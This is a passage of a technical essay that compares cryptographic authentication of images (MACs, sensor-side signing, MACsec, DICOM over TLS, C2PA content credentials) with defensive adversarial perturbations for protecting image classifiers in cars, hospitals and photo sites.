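A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short tag that the sender computes from the data and a secret key. The receiver, who has the same key, recomputes the tag and compares the two. If the tag is 128 bits long, an attacker without the key has about one chance in 3 × 10³⁸ of guessing it. A digital signature serves the same purpose with two keys, a private key that the sender uses to sign the data and a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature.

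Unlike either of these methods, encryption hides the data, which also prevents an attacker from computing a perturbation for a particular image. But encryption alone doesn't prevent changes. With the common cipher mode AES-CTR, for example, flipping a bit of the encrypted image flips the same bit of the decrypted one, so the sender also needs a MAC.

Signing doesn't require a surrogate model, a guess at the label or a robust classifier. The receiver discards an altered image before classifying it, so even a classifier with zero robust accuracy is safe from changes made after signing.

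Protecting data this way also takes little time and adds little data. *Trustworthy and Privacy-Aware Sensing for Internet of Things* (2018) describes a prototype camera that processed a frame of 640 by 480 pixels in 27 milliseconds, fast enough for its sensor's 30 frames per second. The protection added 416 bits to a whole recording, or 0.008% of the size of one frame. MSPD takes 260 milliseconds on a data-centre processor for an image with a sixth as many pixels. The comparison slightly favours the prototype, because it signed each recording only once. A car needs a tag on every frame because it can't wait for a recording to end.

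### An attacker with no budget

A perturbation budget assumes that the attacker will make only small changes, usually because people would notice larger ones. That makes sense for a holiday photo or a scan that a radiologist will read, but nobody watches the frames travelling from a car's camera to its computer. An attacker on that link has no reason to stop at 8/255 and can replace the whole image, as Peri and Wool did with their fake stop signs. Replacing the image also removes the defensive perturbation.

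The attacker can also record a protected frame of an empty road and send it again later, when someone is crossing. Robustification doesn't prevent this either, because the replayed frame is still protected and the classifier will reliably report an empty road.

A MAC exposes the replaced image immediately, but a replayed frame has a valid tag. The sender therefore has to include something that changes every time. *Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* (2025) describes a protected frame on a vehicle network as

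P = ⟨D, MAC(K, D)⟩, where D = ⟨L, I, M⟩

Here K is the shared key, M is the message and L is control information such as the sender's and receiver's addresses. I includes a freshness value, which the receiver uses to reject old frames. An attacker who updates the freshness value would need a new tag, which they can't compute without the key.

Ordinary error checks cannot replace cryptographic authentication. MIPI Alliance, the industry group that maintains the CSI-2 camera link, lists a checksum and a frame counter among the link's safety features for detecting transmission errors and lost or repeated frames. An attacker can recompute the checksum because it uses no secret key, and can rewrite the counter unless a message authentication code (MAC) covers it.

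The random frame widths that Peri and Wool tested are also much weaker than a MAC. When the attacker replaced whole frames, the software detected about 20% of the replaced frames with one random bit per frame and 70% with three. If it had detected every wrong width, the detection rates would have been 50% and 87.5%.

However, a MAC can't repair a damaged image. An attacker who alters one bit of every frame leaves the receiver with no authenticated images. Peri and Wool's attacker wanted the car to stop safely, which is what would happen if the car were designed to stop whenever its camera failed authentication. Robustification would preserve the correct classification if the attacker made only small changes, but it wouldn't help if the attacker cut the cable.

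### Cameras in vehicles

Standard CSI-2 links have no authentication, but an optional extension adds it. MIPI Alliance's *MIPI Camera Security Framework* describes how the sensor and the processor first verify each other's identity and set up a secure session. The sensor then adds message authentication codes (MACs) to the image data. A simple sensor can use AES-CMAC without encryption, and one with more hardware can use AES-GMAC with or without encryption. The manufacturer chooses whether to send a MAC with every message, every type of data or every frame.

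A tag adds very little data. An 8-megapixel frame with 12 bits per pixel contains 96 million bits, so one 128-bit tag increases its size by about one part in 750,000.

The sensor chip computes the tag and the processor checks it, so the protection covers every cable and connecting chip between them. The check would expose both the replacement sensor and the programmable chip described earlier, which act on the data before software robustification can run.

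Manufacturers can also protect only part of a frame, or none of it, to save power and computing time. An attacker could then put a perturbation in the unprotected part. *Signing Right Away* points out that the framework assures only the processor inside a closed system. Both ends share the key, so a tag can't prove to an outsider, such as a court, which of them produced the image.

The commands sent to the camera need protection too. An attacker who could change the exposure, for instance, might make the sensor produce a useless image that still has a valid tag. MIPI Alliance's *What’s New in MIPI Security* reports that a specification for protecting this control channel came out in December 2025. Security also lengthens start-up, because the sensor and processor have to complete a handshake before secure video begins. The Alliance planned an optional mode for 2026 that would halve the number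 of handshake operations.

Suitable sensors are available or forthcoming. *CMOS image sensor supports MIPI CSE 2.0 cybersecurity standard* (Traiger, 2025) describes an 8-megapixel OMNIVISION sensor for driver assistance that supports the MIPI extension. OPLI's *IMX828 CMOS image sensor for automotive cameras with built-in MIPI A-PHY interface* lists authentication and tamper detection as options on a Sony sensor. Embedded Computing Design's *Understanding the Need for Cyber-Secure Image Sensors in ADAS* describes onsemi sensors that add a MAC to the video stream. A car maker still has to choose a compatible processor and turn the protection on, and most cars already on the road will keep their current cameras.

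MACsec can authenticate each network frame from an Ethernet camera, such as the one Peri and Wool attacked. However, any device that holds the shared key can create valid authentication tags. Peri and Wool's attacker starts by taking over another component in the car, and if that component has the key, the attacker can forge the camera's video. *Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* discusses authenticating the individual sender, which addresses this problem.

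UN Regulation No. 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new vehicle types in the countries that apply it. Manufacturers must assess threats such as forged messages and reduce the risks, but the regulation doesn't prescribe MIPI's framework or MACsec.

### Scans in hospitals

DICOM, the standard for storing and sending medical images, has supported TLS since 1999. TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary websites, encrypts and authenticates the data. If the hospital in the CT-GAN test had configured TLS properly, the hidden computer could have blocked scans but not altered them unnoticed.

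The DICOM standard doesn't require encryption. DICOM's *Security* leaves the decision to manufacturers and hospitals, and describes sending unencrypted DICOM through an encrypted VPN as quite common between sites. Such a VPN protects scans as they travel between hospitals, but not from a device hidden inside a hospital, like the one the CT-GAN team used.

TrendAI's *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare* reports a search in November and December 2025 that found 3,627 DICOM servers open to the internet. Only five of them (0.14%) used the network port reserved for DICOM over TLS, though some others may have used TLS on a different port. The figure shows that badly protected servers are still common, but it is a poor estimate of how many hospitals encrypt their internal traffic, because a hospital that leaves its server open to the internet is probably careless about encryption too.

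TLS protects a scan only in transit, whereas a digital signature stays with the file and can also reveal changes made later in the archive. DICOM has allowed signatures since 2001, but in 2020 very few scanners could create them, and hospitals had no widely accepted way to distribute and renew the certificates that signing requires.

A hospital with an old scanner can connect it to a small computer that signs each scan or sends it over TLS, and a second computer at the archive can check each scan it receives. If the hospital couldn't change the scanner's software, it would need a similar computer to run preemptive robustification, so the scanner's age isn't much of a reason to choose robustification over signing.

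### Cameras and phones that sign photographs

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching to a photograph a signed record of its origin and edits. Support for the standard has grown unevenly. PetaPixel complained in *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) that Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones attached the record only to pictures edited with AI.

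Several companies have expanded their support since then:

- **Google.** The Pixel 10's camera app signs every JPEG photograph. Google (2025) uses each key for only one image, so that nobody can link two photographs through their signatures.
- **Canon.** Canon (2026) began offering a system for news organisations in May 2026, initially in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, with support for two camera models.
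- **Sony.** Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* covers still images but, as of December 2026, not video.
- **Apple.** In September 2026, Apple (2026) introduced its own system, Apple Reference Image, as an optional mode for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max.

Apple objects that other systems sign a photograph only after the phone has processed it. An attacker could insert false pixels on the link from the sensor, or take over the operating system and change the picture before the phone signs it. In Apple's system, the sensor signs the pixel data immediately after capture. The phone then uploads the data to Apple's servers, which turn it into a viewable picture and sign the result.

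The signed data also includes two timestamps from Apple, one from before the photograph and one from after it. The phone requests a new timestamp about every 15 minutes, and the most recent one before the photograph sets the earliest time it could have been taken. An attacker therefore can't pass off an old photograph as new to someone who checks the times. *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's description of a way to revoke individual photographs, or all photographs from one sensor, if someone creates a fraudulent one.

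These systems depend on the security of the device. Google acknowledges that its signatures are only as reliable as the app and the operating system. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) shows that compromised Android phones can produce valid signatures for false images. Robustification on a phone has the same weakness.

A user who wants both kinds of protection has to robustify the picture before signing it, because changing the pixels afterwards would invalidate the signature. If the camera signs the picture itself, the user has to add the robustification as a recorded edit and sign the file again.

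The larger problem for a photo site is that most photographs have no signature. The site can't reject them all, so an attacker can alter a signed photograph, delete the signature and pass on what looks like an ordinary unsigned file. A car manufacturer controls both ends of the link, so the car's computer can avoid this by rejecting every frame without a valid tag.

### False signals before there is anything to sign

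Signing and robustification both start from the sensor's output, so neither protects against an attacker who changes what the sensor records. The simplest such attack is to put a screen in front of the lens. The camera then signs a false image, and robustification may make things worse by helping the wrong label survive later changes. Sony's cameras can check whether the subject is three-dimensional, but a signature alone shows only that a camera took the picture.

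Radio interference can also change an image, as the 3-watt laboratory test described earlier showed. A tag detects this only if it is computed before the interference changes the data. A tag computed by the sensor will no longer match if interference then alters the digital data on the cable. But if the processor computes the tag at the far end of the cable, the tag covers the altered image and the check succeeds.

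CCD sensors, an older type still found in some scientific and industrial cameras, output voltages that a separate converter turns into numbers. Radio waves can disturb those voltages before there is any digital data to sign. Checking the light-shielded pixels described earlier is a more promising defence.

### When robustification adds something

Signing works only if the receiver checks the signature, and a person posting a photograph can't make a website do that. The main advantage of robustification is that it needs no such check, though the methods have other requirements.

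An old receiver's classifier probably had only ordinary training, and MSPD does almost nothing for such classifiers. An owner willing to install a robust classifier could probably also install a program that checks signatures before the data reaches it. MSPD is therefore useful mainly when the site already has a robust classifier but doesn't check signatures. FPR may help an ordinary classifier, but only against attackers who lack the classifier's gradients and don't first undo the sharpening.

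Recompression is a better argument for a defensive perturbation. A site or messaging app that saves a photograph again at lower quality changes the file, so the original signature no longer matches. The company could check the signature first and then sign the new version, but the sender can't count on that. A defensive perturbation is part of the image itself, and the JPEG tests described earlier suggest that some of its effect survives recompression. However, those tests don't fully match this situation, and they provide little evidence about cropping or resizing.

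Someone may also tamper with a photograph after the company has decrypted it. TLS no longer protects the photograph, but a signature on the file still does if the company checks it just before classification. If the company doesn't check it, robustification could help. The attacker would be an employee or an intruder inside the company, who might well have the target classifier's gradients. They would also need a reason to keep the change small, such as the risk that the person who posted the photograph will look at it again. An intruder who can reach the classifier's output could change the label instead of altering the photograph.

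The most convincing case for using a defensive perturbation instead of a signature is a photograph that many people copy and repost. The signed record is lost as soon as one of them uses a program that doesn't preserve it, and later receivers can't contact the original sender. The perturbation may last through several copies. But each person who handles the photograph could also alter it, and two people who each use a budget of 8/255 could together move a pixel value by 16/255. MSPD still helped a robust classifier at an attack budget of 16/255, but the classifier was far less accurate than at 8/255.

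The sender can robustify such photographs first and then sign them. If the signature is intact, the receiver can verify that the file is exactly the one that was signed. If the signature is missing, the perturbation may still help a partly robust classifier, provided that nobody has replaced the picture or changed it too much.
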